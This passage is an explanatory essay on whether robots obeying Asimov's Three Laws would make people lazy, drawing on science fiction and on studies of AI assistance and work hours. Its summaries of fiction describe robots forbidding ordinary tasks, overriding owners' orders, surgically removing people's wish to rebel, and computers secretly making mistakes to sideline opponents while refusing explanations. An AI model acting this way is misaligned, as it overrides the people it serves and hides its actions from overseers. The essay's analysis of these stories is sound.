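# Would robots bound by safety laws make humanity lazy? The argument, the evidence on dependence, and the difficulty of changing the laws

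## What is the argument that robots would make humanity lazy?

The argument is that robots would make humanity lazy by working exactly as their makers intended. If robots did all the work that people now do and also kept them out of danger, people would have little reason to exert themselves. They would lose the skills they no longer used, their children would never learn those skills, and humanity as a whole might stop developing.

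The argument developed around the fiction of Isaac Asimov (1920–1992), the American writer and biochemist whose robots have three built-in safety rules. Since the rules seem to cause the laziness, the natural remedy is to change them, but each new version seems to create another way for things to go wrong.

### The Three Laws of Robotics

Asimov's rules, in order of priority, amount to this:

- First Law: a robot may not injure a human being, nor may it let anyone come to harm through its own inaction.
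- Second Law: a robot must do what people tell it to do, unless obeying would break the First Law.
- Third Law: a robot must protect itself, unless that would mean breaking either of the other two laws.

According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, the First Law appeared alone in "Liar!", a May 1941 story, and all three appeared together in "Runaround", which the magazine *Astounding* printed in March 1942. Asimov credited the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell Jr, with formulating the laws in a conversation in December 1940. Campbell thought they were already implicit in the robot stories Asimov had written by then.

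Asimov wanted to avoid the overused plot in which a robot destroys its maker. He wrote that his own robots were "machines designed by engineers", and engineers fit their machines with safeguards. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), Roger Clarke, an Australian information technology consultant, quotes this remark and treats the stories as a thought experiment in design. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Asimov, Isaac*, the laws helped end the pulp magazines' portrayal of robots as metal monsters.

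"Runaround" shows how the ranking works. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool, without knowing that the place is dangerous to robots. They give the order casually, so it is weak, while Speedy's makers had strengthened its Third Law because it was expensive. At a certain distance from the pool, the order and the drive for self-preservation balance, and Speedy circles endlessly. It comes back only when a human life is at stake, because the First Law outranks the other two. A new order and a new threat to the robot both fail to bring it home.

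The second half of the First Law, the inaction clause, requires a robot to step in if its owner is about to fall off a ladder, whether or not anyone asks. A plain ban on injuring people would let the robot stand by. The Second Law also requires the robot to do what people ask. Because the First Law takes priority, the robot must refuse the order "leave me alone, I want to do it myself" if it expects harm to follow. Clarke points out that the laws therefore give robots an explicit ability to disobey.

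The argument therefore depends largely on what counts as harm, which the laws do not define. In "Liar!" a mind-reading robot treats hurt feelings as harm, so it gives people the answers they want to hear instead of the correct ones. A robot that also treated frustration and failure as harm would have reason to spare people most of what learning anything difficult involves.

### The argument in seven steps

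Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Robots that must protect people and obey them take over humanity's work and its risks.
2. People, who now have less need to try, make less effort.
3. The skills that people stop using fade, and the young do not learn new ones.
4. The loss spreads from individuals to the whole of society, and it persists from one generation to the next.
5. Humanity's evolution slows down or goes into reverse.
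6. Somebody should therefore change the robots' laws.
7. But changed laws fail too, in ways of their own.

Parts of this chain appear in fiction. Asimov (1950), *I, Robot*, treats step 1 with some warmth, as an elderly robot specialist remembers that humanity once faced the universe alone, before it had helpers stronger and more faithful than itself. Jack Williamson wrote a darker version, in which humanoids protect people to the point of taking away their freedom, as Stoddard (2006) recounts in *Perfect Servants*. Asimov's later novels are also darker, with robot-dependent Spacer worlds facing rival settlers who shun robots, a contrast that Fandom's *Robots and Empire* summarises.

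Clarke makes most of the argument in one sentence. He writes that without life's challenges, humanity "naturally regresses into peace and quietude" and stagnates. The word "naturally" replaces steps 2, 3 and 4. Clarke was describing where Asimov's novels lead, and he offers no evidence that real people would go the same way.

The seven steps are also different kinds of claim, so no single body of evidence could settle them all. Within the fiction, step 1 follows almost by logic. If robots are capable, plentiful and bound by the laws, they will do whatever people order and take over whatever looks dangerous. Outside it, whether robots will be that capable and plentiful is an open question, so step 1 is a forecast about technology and economics.

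Steps 2 to 5 are empirical, and each could be false even if the one before it were true. People might put less effort into chores and more into something else. A skill might fade in most people but survive in a school or a profession. A society might forget a great deal without any genetic change. If each step had, for illustration, an 80 percent chance of being true given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. A chain of individually plausible steps can therefore be doubtful as a whole. But the case for doing something does not require all four. People who could no longer run their own power stations would have good reason to worry at step 4, whether or not their genes were changing.

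Step 6 rests on values. Someone could accept every earlier step and still answer that a long, safe and idle life is a good one. To conclude that the laws should change, a person has to believe that skill, striving or self-government is worth some loss of safety and comfort, and that it is acceptable to impose that trade on people who would rather keep the robot. Reducing effort is a large part of what robots are for. Clarke lists relief from mundane work and from dangerous workplaces among their benefits, but he also warns that replacing people with machines may undermine people's self-respect. Both can be true, and measurement can't determine how to weigh one against the other.

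Step 7 mixes logic with experience. Logic allows two rules to conflict, and Speedy's circle is an example. The claim that every possible set of rules must fail is far stronger. Clarke comes close to it when he concludes that Asimov's stories, taken together, disprove the idea that a set of rules can reliably constrain robots. But a story can only show that a failure is conceivable, not how often it would happen or how bad it would be. Asimov also had a professional interest in failure, since a robot whose laws worked smoothly would have given him no plot. He wrote of his "great relief" that the laws stayed ambiguous enough to supply new stories. The best-known revisions of the laws also come from fiction. Asimov's later Zeroth Law ranks humanity above any individual, and Roger MacBride Allen's New Laws replace obedience with cooperation.

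### What "lazy" and "evolution" mean

People in this debate use "lazy" to mean at least three things. The first is less effort on a particular task, as when someone accepts a spelling checker's correction without reading it. The second is less work over a lifetime, through shorter hours, earlier retirement or no job at all. The third is a loss of ambition, so that a person no longer attempts anything hard.

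These can easily occur separately. A retired teacher who spends her mornings learning the cello does no paid work but has plenty of ambition. An accountant who works sixty hours a week may accept every figure the software proposes without checking it. An experiment on careless checking is therefore weak evidence about what people would do with a life free of work, and statistics on working hours are weak evidence about ambition.

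The argument shifts between these meanings of laziness. Less effort on tasks is enough for step 2. Steps 4 and 5 depend much more on lost ambition, because people with free time and some drive could keep up old skills for their own sake or develop new ones. Step 3 does not require laziness in any sense, because people lose skills they don't practise, even if they are busy all day with other things.

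"Evolution" has two meanings here. Genetic evolution is change over generations in how common different gene variants are in a population. Cultural evolution is change over generations in what people learn from one another, such as languages, techniques, institutions and recipes. A woman who forgets how to do long division does not pass on that loss through her genes. Her children will lack the skill only if nobody teaches them, but that can happen within a single generation. Robots could alter genetic evolution only by changing which people survive and have children, and the effects would usually take many generations to show.

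Clarke describes a cultural stagnation in which humanity has grown "placid, comfortable, and unmoving". He makes no claim about genes. Readers who hear "humanity would stop evolving" may well think of biological evolution, but that is a separate claim that would need its own evidence.

### Capability and assisted performance

The distinction between assisted performance and capability also matters throughout this subject. Assisted performance is what a person achieves with the machine's help, and capability is what the person can do without it.

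Phone navigation is an everyday example. A driver who follows spoken directions across a strange city arrives on time, by a sensible route, and perhaps avoids a traffic jam that no map would have shown. Her assisted performance is excellent, but it doesn't show her capability, which is whether she could retrace the route, read the road signs or work out which way is north if the battery died on the way home.

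Over a year of navigating by phone, a driver's journeys may get faster while her sense of the city gets worse. She may not notice the decline, because she experiences the faster journeys day to day. Finding out how the phone has affected her requires testing her without it and, ideally, comparing her with a similar driver who never used one. A study that measures only how well people do with a machine's help cannot show whether they have lost any ability of their own.

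If the driver scored low without the phone, she might have forgotten her way around the city, or she might have relied on the phone since moving there and never learned it. Only the first case is deskilling, the loss of a skill that someone already had. The remedies differ because a person who has forgotten a skill can often regain it with practice, while a person who never learned it has to start from the beginning.

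Losing a skill is not always serious. If phones almost never fail and a wrong turn adds only ten minutes to a trip, most drivers will reasonably accept being worse at finding their own way. The loss matters more when the machine can fail at a bad moment, or when a person has to judge whether its answer is right. Asimov's robots are an extreme case. They are so dependable that people might not notice the loss for centuries, and so widely used that people might lose almost every skill at once.

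### The worry before and after Asimov

This fear is much older than robots. In Plato's *Phaedrus* (Fowler's translation, 1914), the Egyptian god Theuth invents writing and presents it to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that writing will instead produce forgetfulness, because those who learn it "will not practice their memory". This is step 3 of the argument, and it explains why the skill weakens, which is that the tool removes the occasion for practice. Thamus is making a claim about capability, while Theuth was thinking of assisted performance. Thamus adds that the person who invents an art is not the one to judge whether it helps or harms its users.

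Civilisation did rather well after people took up writing, but that is a weak reason not to worry about robots. Plato's Thamus may have been right that writing would weaken unaided memory and wrong that the loss mattered. Writing also only stores what someone has thought, so the reader still has to understand it and act on it, whereas the robots in the argument would do the thinking and the acting as well.

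E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) comes much closer to the modern version. Humanity lives apart in small underground rooms, where an all-powerful Machine meets every need. Vashti, a woman with a face "as white as a fungus", is content in her armchair and dismisses her son's warnings that the Machine is failing. When it breaks down, people understand their position too late, and only those who live on the surface are left to rebuild. Forster adds step 4 to Plato's version. Plato's forgetful reader could still turn to a neighbour with a better memory, but almost nobody in Forster's world has kept the capability that everyone now needs.

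Plato and Forster made the argument without the Three Laws. In Asimov's fiction, the laws are part of each robot's foundational programming (Deseret News, 2026), but today's AI systems have no such layer. Developers train the language models behind chatbots on large amounts of text, then use further training and written guidance to make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. These methods do not make any kind of behaviour impossible. Few commentators think the laws would work even if someone could install them. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, finds three major problems with applying them to the real world, and The Conversation's *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be* calls them hard to interpret and inadequate as an ethical basis for robots that deal with people.

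This matters to only part of the argument. The laws are relevant to step 1, because they explain why robots would take over so much, and to steps 6 and 7, in which someone tries to rewrite them. Steps 2 to 5 are about people, and would apply to any machine helpful and reliable enough that people stop doing the task themselves. For example, the reason a phone gives good directions makes no difference to how well a driver who uses it remembers the streets.

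## Would robots that obey Asimov's laws leave people with nothing to do?

Asimov's laws would require robots to take over dangerous tasks and would let people hand over tedious ones. People would still have plenty to do, including singing, chess and most conversation. They would have nothing to do only if robots interpreted harm very broadly, or if people also gave up the tasks they liked. Writers who started from almost the same rules have imagined very different outcomes.

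### What the laws require

Under the inaction clause, a robot may not ignore a risk just because it is small or because the person would happily accept it. Suppose a man who loves cooking has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning himself each time he makes dinner, and his robot could make the same dinner without putting anyone at risk. The man thinks a pleasant hour of cooking is worth the slight chance of a burn, but the robot can consider only the burn, because the First Law is about harm and makes no allowance for the benefits of taking a risk.

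Let p be the chance of an injury and h its severity, so that p × h is the expected harm. The man should cook if cooking is worth more to him than p × h, but the robot must stop him if p × h is greater than the harm of stopping him. The robot's test leaves out the practice he would get, and it also leaves out the value he puts on cooking, unless the robot counts his disappointment as harm.

The Second Law covers the safe but boring tasks. A robot will wash the dishes or fill in a tax return if someone tells it to, but the law doesn't require it to volunteer, so someone who enjoys ironing can keep doing it by not giving the order. This protection might be weak, though. Clarke points out that it would be tiresome to keep instructing robots, and he infers that Asimov's robots also follow an unwritten, lower-ranking law to perform the duties their makers programmed them for. Under that law, the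 robot irons by default and the person has to tell it to stop.

People could also use the Second Law to keep learning. A robot told "Show me how, but let me do it" must obey if the task is safe. But according to Clarke, the laws rank no human above any other, not even the robot's owner, so anyone else can countermand that order. A father might tell the household robot to let his daughter tie her own shoes, and she might tell it to tie them for her. The best reason for preferring the father's order is that the girl will need to know how to tie her shoes one day, but the laws don't include that kind of reason.

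Asimov's own robots tolerate more risk than this literal reading suggests. Almost anything a robot does carries some risk to somebody, so a useful robot has to judge how much is acceptable. Clarke gives the example of "Robbie", in which a robot snatches a girl from the path of a tractor so fast that it knocks the breath out of her. Robots that couldn't make this judgment would behave like those in "Little Lost Robot", which rush to rescue people from brief and fairly harmless doses of radiation.

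The laws also make robots unsuitable for some jobs. A robot that can't hurt anyone would struggle to discipline children or prisoners, and Clarke suggests that the practical course would be to keep robots out of operating theatres, where surgeons may have to make hard choices between patients. He also cites a story in which engineers have to send a man to find a fault in a machine, because nobody can give a robot precise instructions for finding an unknown fault. A cleverer robot might overcome that last obstacle, but the others come from the laws themselves and would remain.

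### "With Folded Hands"

In "With Folded Hands," Jack Williamson imagined robots that considered no risk tolerable. The story appeared in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction, which had printed "Runaround" five years earlier. Stoddard explains in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”* that Williamson looked at Asimov's benevolent robots from a different angle rather than returning to the old plot of the hostile robot.

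The main character, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in a small town. A new company opens nearby with a far better product, the humanoids, which are small black machines controlled by a single brain on a distant planet. Their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They give every household a free trial, then ask people to sign over their property in return for permanent service. One of Underhill's salesmen resigns because his new humanoid told him he doesn't have to work any more. Underhill tells another humanoid that he would rather run his own business and look after himself. It replies that the Prime Directive makes this impossible.

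Many of the restrictions that follow are about safety. Driving is too dangerous for people, so every car will have a humanoid driver. Underhill's wife, Aurora, may not cook, because kitchens have sharp tools and hot surfaces. Stoddard notes that she may not read novels either, because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. Kirkus Reviews' review of a later edition, *The Humanoids*, describes a world without anything "dangerous, exciting, or new".

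Other restrictions have little to do with danger. In one scene of the story, reprinted in *Men and Machines* (Silverberg, 1968), the humanoids rebuild Underhill's house with doors that only they can operate. When he asks for door knobs so that he can get into his own bathroom, a humanoid tells him that people don't need to open doors, since its service "includes every task". The humanoids treat "serve" as a duty to do everything, including things he has asked to do himself. At the end of the story, Underhill sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

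Underhill is not lazy, though. He whistles while he mends a screen door, and as a boy he wanted to build power plants. He keeps his skills and his ambition until the humanoids stop him from using them. His story therefore illustrates step 1 of the argument well, in which robots take over humanity's work, but it does little to illustrate step 2, in which people with less need to try stop trying. Aurora comes closer to illustrating step 2. She is delighted when a humanoid cleans the house, cooks an elaborate dinner, does her hair and gives their daughter a music lesson, all in one day.

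Aurora's delight also limits what her husband can do. When Underhill orders the humanoid out of the house, it refuses because she has accepted the trial. His business fails because of other people's choices too. Nobody will buy an android after seeing a humanoid, and when he tries selling toys instead, the humanoids are already giving toys away. Even if the humanoids couldn't forbid anything, Underhill would lose much of his working life because he has no customers.

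The humanoids' duty to obey does not protect people from them. When people find the humanoids' care unbearable, the humanoids operate on their brains to remove the wish to rebel. Asimov's laws would not obviously prevent this, since they also rank protecting people above obeying them. The humanoids' inventor, an old man called Sledge, admits to Underhill that he wrote the Prime Directive without knowing where it would lead. He had exempted himself as a precaution, so the humanoids may not enter his home or help him unless he asks.

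### "The Evitable Conflict"

In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*, four giant computers called the Machines have taken over the world peacefully. They obey the First Law and manage the economies of four regions with a total of 3.3 billion people. War, famine and unemployment have disappeared, and people follow the Machines' advice because it is the best available.

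People still have plenty to do. When Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, tours the regions, the official in charge of the Tropics tells him that labour is always short and calls the Machine a labour-saving device that his people could do without if they had to. His northern counterpart says capable people are still in demand, such as the buyers who grade cotton by pulling out a tuft, feeling it and touching it with their tongues. The buyers can't explain their judgement, so nobody knows what data to give the Machine. The other two officials sound less energetic. The one in the East says his job is largely a sinecure, and the one in Europe describes her region as a sleepy place where nobody expects much of her.

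Every region in Asimov's story has a Machine, so the Machines alone can't explain why some regions are lively and one is tired. The East has increased its yeast industry twentyfold in the ten years since its Machine started work in earnest, and immigrants are arriving in the Tropics faster than babies are being born there. Only Europe has a shrinking population, and its decline began half a century ago, well before the Machines could have caused it.

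People have lost control over where the economy is going. Byerley is worried because the Machines have begun making small mistakes. A canal in Mexico is two months late, a Spanish mercury mine is producing less than expected, and an iodine manufacturer has gone out of business because his Machine didn't warn him about a more efficient competitor. Byerley suspects that the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful people who dislike taking instructions from Machines, is deliberately ignoring those instructions.

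Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, disagrees. She argues that a Machine would know which executives tended to disobey it and would adjust its answers so that their disobedience led to the right result. The mistakes must therefore be deliberate. Everyone who has lost out belongs to the Society. Calvin concludes that the Machines now apply the First Law to humanity as a whole, an idea that Asimov later turned into the Zeroth Law. The Machines believe that humanity would suffer if they were destroyed, so they move their opponents into jobs where they can do no damage, hurting them as little as possible.

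Clarke calls the mistakes "artificial stupidity" and says the Machines make them so that people will think robots are fallible and humans still have a role. The story doesn't support this. Calvin says the Machines are getting rid of a threat, and Stoddard also reads the mistakes as a way of weakening the executives who oppose planning by Machines. Clarke is right that the Machines spare people's feelings, but they do that by keeping quiet. When Byerley asks a Machine to explain one of the mistakes, it answers only that "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin thinks the truth would hurt people's pride, and that the First Law forbids the Machines to make people unhappy. She admits she is guessing, and nobody in the story proves her right.

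If Clarke were right, the Machines would be trying to keep people motivated by letting them feel useful. If Calvin is right, they are taking positions of influence away from the people who most want to make their own decisions, and who are probably the least likely to become lazy.

Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because people were always at the mercy of the weather, war and economic forces that they didn't understand. Her reply is only partly convincing, because people can have little control over events and still get a lot of practice in coping with them. A farmer can't prevent a drought, but he still has to decide what to plant and when to sell, and he gets better at both by doing them.

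### Solaria, the Spacers and the Settlers

In Asimov's novels, robots have served whole societies for centuries. The Spacers are descended from people who left Earth early and colonised fifty planets with the help of robots. The Settlers left Earth much later and avoid robots. By the time of *Robots and Empire* (1985), the Spacers have long since stopped founding new colonies, while the Settlers are spreading quickly to new planets.

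The most extreme Spacer world is Solaria, the setting of *The Naked Sun* (1957). It has about 20,000 people and 10,000 robots for each of them. Solarians live alone or with a spouse on enormous estates, talk to one another through projected images and find it repulsive to share a room. After investigating a murder there, Elijah Baley, a detective from Earth, tells his superior that the Solarians have given up cooperation between people, which he calls the tribe. He thinks this is a greater loss than fire or tools would be, because people needed cooperation to develop everything else.

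Baley is describing isolation, which is different from laziness. The Solarians he meets include a roboticist, an artist and the planet's only sociologist, and they take their work seriously. But they mostly work alone, with few colleagues to correct their errors or build on their ideas. The robots made this way of life possible, since no Solarian needs another person to grow food or build a house. It is less clear that the robots caused it, because they could also have freed the Solarians to spend all day together.

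The comparison between Spacers and Settlers has a similar weakness. Spacers can live for three or four centuries, while Settlers have ordinary human lifespans. Someone who expects to live another 300 years can put off a difficult project and has more to lose on a dangerous voyage. The Spacer worlds also have small populations. The Settlers were willing to leave home and start again somewhere unfamiliar, so they were probably more adventurous than average to begin with. To isolate the effect of robots, one would need to compare two groups that were alike in all these ways but only one of which had robots.

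Baley's own planet, Earth, weakens the case for blaming the robots. People there resent robots and keep most of them outside the cities. Yet they too have stopped exploring, and they live in enclosed cities because they are afraid of open spaces. Baley tells his superior that Earth is Solaria turned inside out, because its people have isolated themselves from the rest of the galaxy just as the Solarians have from each other.

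Clarke bases his claim that humanity would stagnate under robot dominance on Asimov's later novels. He quotes a remark in *The Robots of Dawn* (1983) that history "grew less interesting as it went along", and adds that Asimov's robots could take over without force. But his discussion combines two possible causes of stagnation: robots doing all the work, and robots secretly steering human affairs, as a telepathic robot does in these novels. Only the first is part of the argument about laziness. A ban on manipulation would deal with the secret steering, but robots would still do all the work.

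### "R.U.R."

The Czech writer Karel Čapek connected robots with human decline before Asimov wrote anything. His play *R.U.R.* (1921) introduced the word "robot" to the stage, and people mostly remember it for its ending, in which the robots rebel and wipe out humanity. But humanity is already in trouble by then because women have stopped having children.

The director of the robot factory had hoped to abolish labour so that people could spend their lives perfecting themselves. Alquist, the factory's head of construction, attributes the lack of children to that plan. He says people have become unnecessary because they no longer have to work or struggle. Čapek doesn't explain why this would stop people having children, and the play is no evidence that it would. But it does raise a possibility that doesn't depend on people losing skills, since a society of clever, energetic people would still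 die out if they had no children.

The robots in Čapek's play have no equivalent of the Three Laws. They take over people's work because they are cheap and capable. The laws may make people more willing to trust robots, but in the play human labour becomes unnecessary without them. Alquist, who likes to calm himself by laying bricks, is the one person the robots spare, because he works with his hands as they do.

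### What counts as harm

A robot that counts only bodily injury as harm would stop people from driving, cooking and climbing mountains, but would let them study algebra and play the violin. If it also counts frustration as harm, it may stop those too. According to the Libertarian Futurist Society (2007), the robots in Williamson's novel *The Humanoids* ban fields of study that might cause angst or frustration, and give people who remain unhappy a drug that returns them to a childlike state of mind.

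A robot could also widen the definition of harm to include the loss of an ability. The First Law would then forbid too much help. After ten years of robot dinners, the man who loves cooking might be unable to feed himself if the robot broke down. Taking the pan away from him would reduce the risk of a burn tonight but increase the risk of helplessness later. The robot would have to weigh these risks and sometimes let him cook. This robot would leave people with far more to do, even though the wording of the law would be unchanged.

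Asimov's characters occasionally reason that hurting someone can be for that person's good. Clarke mentions a robot in "The Bicentennial Man" that learns, after many generations, that what looks like cruelty might "in the long run, be kindness". A robot with that insight could let a child fall off a bicycle a few times, but it could also justify a great deal of interference. In an earlier novel, Baley jokes that a robot must not hurt anyone unless it can find a way to prove the hurt is for the person's ultimate good.

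Even a robot with good intentions would find it difficult to weigh an injury against the loss of a skill. A burn is easy to recognise, while a skill fades gradually and its loss may never matter. Clarke notes that Asimov's stories are inconsistent about how a robot should weigh a likely small harm against an unlikely large one. A robot would often face that choice when deciding whether to let someone practise a task, because practice will probably lead to some minor mistakes, while doing the task for them will leave them in serious trouble only on the rare day when no robot is there to help.

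Asimov's laws alone don't determine whether people would be left with nothing to do. In "The Evitable Conflict", machines obey the First Law and people in the Tropics are still busy, while in "With Folded Hands", people end up idle under very similar rules.

The stories can't show which outcome is more likely, because the writers chose the outcomes. Stoddard thinks politics influenced the choice. In his reading, Asimov's Machines are a planned economy as an admirer might imagine it, and Williamson's humanoids are a warning from someone who cared more about individual freedom. Silverberg wrote that many bitter attacks on the machine age had come from authors sitting in air-conditioned rooms at electric typewriters. Those authors had accepted a lot of help from machines and still did difficult work. But neither they nor the characters in these stories are a fair sample of humanity, so they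 can't show how many people would welcome the humanoids, as Aurora does, and how many would ask for door knobs so they could open doors themselves.

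## Do people make less effort when they no longer have to?

People tend to make less effort when they no longer have to, but the measured drop is mostly small. On single tasks, people who have just had a machine's help sometimes give up sooner or look less carefully. Over longer periods, people who receive money they didn't work for usually cut their hours only a little. But no experiment has tested the world that the argument about robots describes, where nobody needs people's work at all.

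### Ten minutes of help from an AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of effort on a task, in three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. The researchers gave people an AI assistant for about ten minutes, took it away without warning and watched what they did next.

In the first experiment, 354 people recruited online worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with simple ones such as 3/5 + 1/4. Roughly half of them had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Everyone worked alone on the last three problems. Participants could click a button to skip any problem. Because pay didn't depend on performance and wrong answers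 weren't penalized, the researchers treated a skip as a sign that someone didn't want to try.

The second experiment repeated the first with more people and a better design, and the third used reading questions like those on the SAT, an American college admissions test. The table shows how people did on the final three problems, after they lost access to the assistant.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
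|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The true effect is probably smaller than the first row shows. The researchers dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 people with it. Someone who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying the assistant's answers, so the exclusions removed the weakest people mainly from the group without AI.

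Liu and colleagues point out this flaw. In the second experiment, which began with 667 people, they screened everyone with three easy problems before any help was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping became too small to distinguish from chance. In the third experiment, which began with 201 people, both gaps were clear. The evidence that people did worse without the assistant is therefore fairly consistent. The evidence that they gave up more easily is clear in the reading test but weaker in the fractions.

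### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second experiment, the researchers asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. About 61 percent said they had mainly asked for answers, 27 percent said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12 percent said they hadn't used it. On the final problems, the people who had asked for answers solved 65 percent and skipped 13 percent. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent, about the same as the people who never had an assistant.

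The participants chose for themselves how to use the assistant, and Liu and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't establish a cause. It therefore doesn't show that answers do harm and hints don't. People who ignored the assistant, for example, solved 89 percent of the final problems, against 77 percent for people who never had one, even though neither group got any help from an AI. Most of that difference presumably comes from the kind of person who turns down answers when they are offered.

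A similar difference in character could explain part of the gap between the people who got hints and those who got answers. All the groups had done about equally well on the three opening problems, which counts against a large difference in skill. But three problems measure skill only roughly, and they show little about how long someone will stay interested. To find out whether hints protect people's effort, researchers would have to randomly assign people to get hints or answers.

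### What a test minutes later can show

A low score on the final problems could reflect a lack of practice rather than less willingness to work. The people without AI had just worked through a dozen fractions on their own. One of the three test problems had also appeared earlier in the set, so the people without AI had already worked on it themselves, while many in the AI group had only copied the answer.

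Skipping is closer to what people mean by laziness. Liu and colleagues suggest that after watching an AI finish a problem in seconds, people change their idea of how long a problem ought to take, and ordinary work then feels harder. If so, each use of the AI would make the next more tempting, and the effect could build into a habit. It could also wear off within the hour. The experiments each lasted about a quarter of an hour and tested people right after they lost the assistant, so the results can't show whether the effect builds or fades.

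Showing a lasting habit would take weeks of repeated tests, with a comparison group that never uses AI. In a four-week study by Rani and colleagues (*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, 2026), participants' accuracy on new questions, measured just after they had used an AI, fell over the weeks. But everyone in the study used the AI, so the decline may have come from boredom. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers nearly three years on a commercial learning platform and finds that students spent less time on maths problems after ChatGPT appeared. This fall in effort lasted, but ChatGPT was still available, and the students might have gone back to their old pace without it.

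In another randomised experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used an AI assistant on a task did no worse on follow-up questions once it was taken away, and those with less education did slightly better. The questions were about the task they had just done, so whatever the AI had explained was still useful. Liu and colleagues gave people new problems, for which answers copied from an AI are of little use.

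### Checking a robot's work

People may also make less effort while the machine is still working beside them. Psychologists call it "social loafing" when people make less effort in a team than alone. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether this happens when the teammate is a robot.

The researchers asked students to search 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults, which took about an hour and a half. The images were blurred, and the students had to move a small window across them to bring each part into focus, so the researchers could record where they looked and for how long. Some students worked alone. Others believed that a robot arm called Panda had already inspected the boards, and saw red marks where it had supposedly found defects. In fact, Panda only moved as if it were inspecting the boards, and the researchers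 had placed the marks. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session but missed five defects in the last quarter.

Of the 42 students in the final analysis, those who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while those who worked with Panda found 3.3. Yet both groups spent the same time searching, uncovered about the same area and rated their own effort equally high. The students with the robot were still doing the job, and a supervisor watching them would have noticed nothing wrong.

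Cymek and colleagues think these students kept moving the window but paid less attention to what it showed. They didn't measure attention directly, however, and there is another possible explanation. By the time Panda made its first mistake, its teammates had gone about an hour without seeing an unmarked defect, while the students working alone had been finding defects throughout. People tend to miss things they have stopped expecting to see, even when they are trying. The result also passes the usual threshold for statistical significance only with a test that looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, people filled gift bags with cotton balls just as quickly and accurately with a robot as they did alone, although they tended to report making less effort.

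According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, people are more likely to loaf when a human partner does the job well. Earlier studies found no loafing with a moderately reliable partner, and a poor partner can make people try harder. If robots have the same effect, people would reduce their effort most when working with the dependable robots of Asimov's stories.

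However, making less effort can be sensible. Panda marked 91 of the 96 defects in the whole session. If its teammates left those marks alone and found on average 3.3 of the remaining five, each team caught about 98 percent of the defects, while students working alone caught about 80 percent. Closer attention would have raised the team's total by about one defect, so the lapse would matter only if the missed defect was dangerous.

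### What office workers report

The survey evidence covers ordinary work, which makes it more realistic than an experiment but harder to interpret. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) and collected 936 examples of how they used AI in their jobs. All of them used tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot at least once a week, according to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025). Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported checking and reworking it more.

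According to Microsoft Research's summary, the survey also suggests that people may review an AI's work less critically when a task seems unimportant and more thoroughly when it matters. This is sensible if they can tell which tasks matter. Low stakes may have affected the fractions experiments too, since participants lost nothing by skipping a problem.

The survey recorded how much effort people thought they were making. It did not measure their effort or test whether they had lost any skill. Such reports can be unreliable. The students working with Panda missed more defects but did not rate their effort any lower. The survey also can't show whether confidence in the AI leads people to check less or whether people who dislike checking persuade themselves that the AI is trustworthy.

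### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

The British economist John Maynard Keynes made the best-known forecast of how much people would work over their whole lives, rather than on a single task. In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, he predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century, and that people might then work about fifteen hours a week.

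Keynes expected people to want a few hours of work to stay contented, even though the economy wouldn't need that much from everyone. Humanity had always struggled to make a living, he thought, and would find the habit hard to break. He looked ahead to the age of leisure with some dread. He saw the wives of rich men in his own day as an early warning, because they had lost their traditional tasks and found nothing to replace them.

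He was roughly right about growth, but a full-time job in most rich countries still takes around 40 hours a week. Over the whole year, including holidays and part-time jobs, American workers average about 35 hours a week and German workers about 26. Germans are not richer than Americans, so wealth alone can't determine how much people work. Laws, taxes, unions and customs must account for much of the difference.

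Hours fell less than Keynes expected partly because higher wages affect work in two opposite ways. If a woman's hourly pay rises fivefold, she can keep her old standard of living by working a fifth as long (the income effect). But each hour she takes off also costs her five times as much in lost pay, which is a reason to keep working (the substitution effect). Keynes gave too little weight to the substitution effect.

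People's wants also grew. Keynes recognised that the need to keep ahead of other people might never be satisfied, but he expected such needs to matter less as everyone became richer. Instead, many have become more expensive to meet. A family that wants a house near a good school, for example, bids against other families whose incomes have also risen. People also took some of their extra leisure by starting work later in life and spending longer in retirement, which doesn't shorten the working week. The gains from growth were uneven, so many workers never had the choice Keynes imagined.

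### A thousand dollars a month

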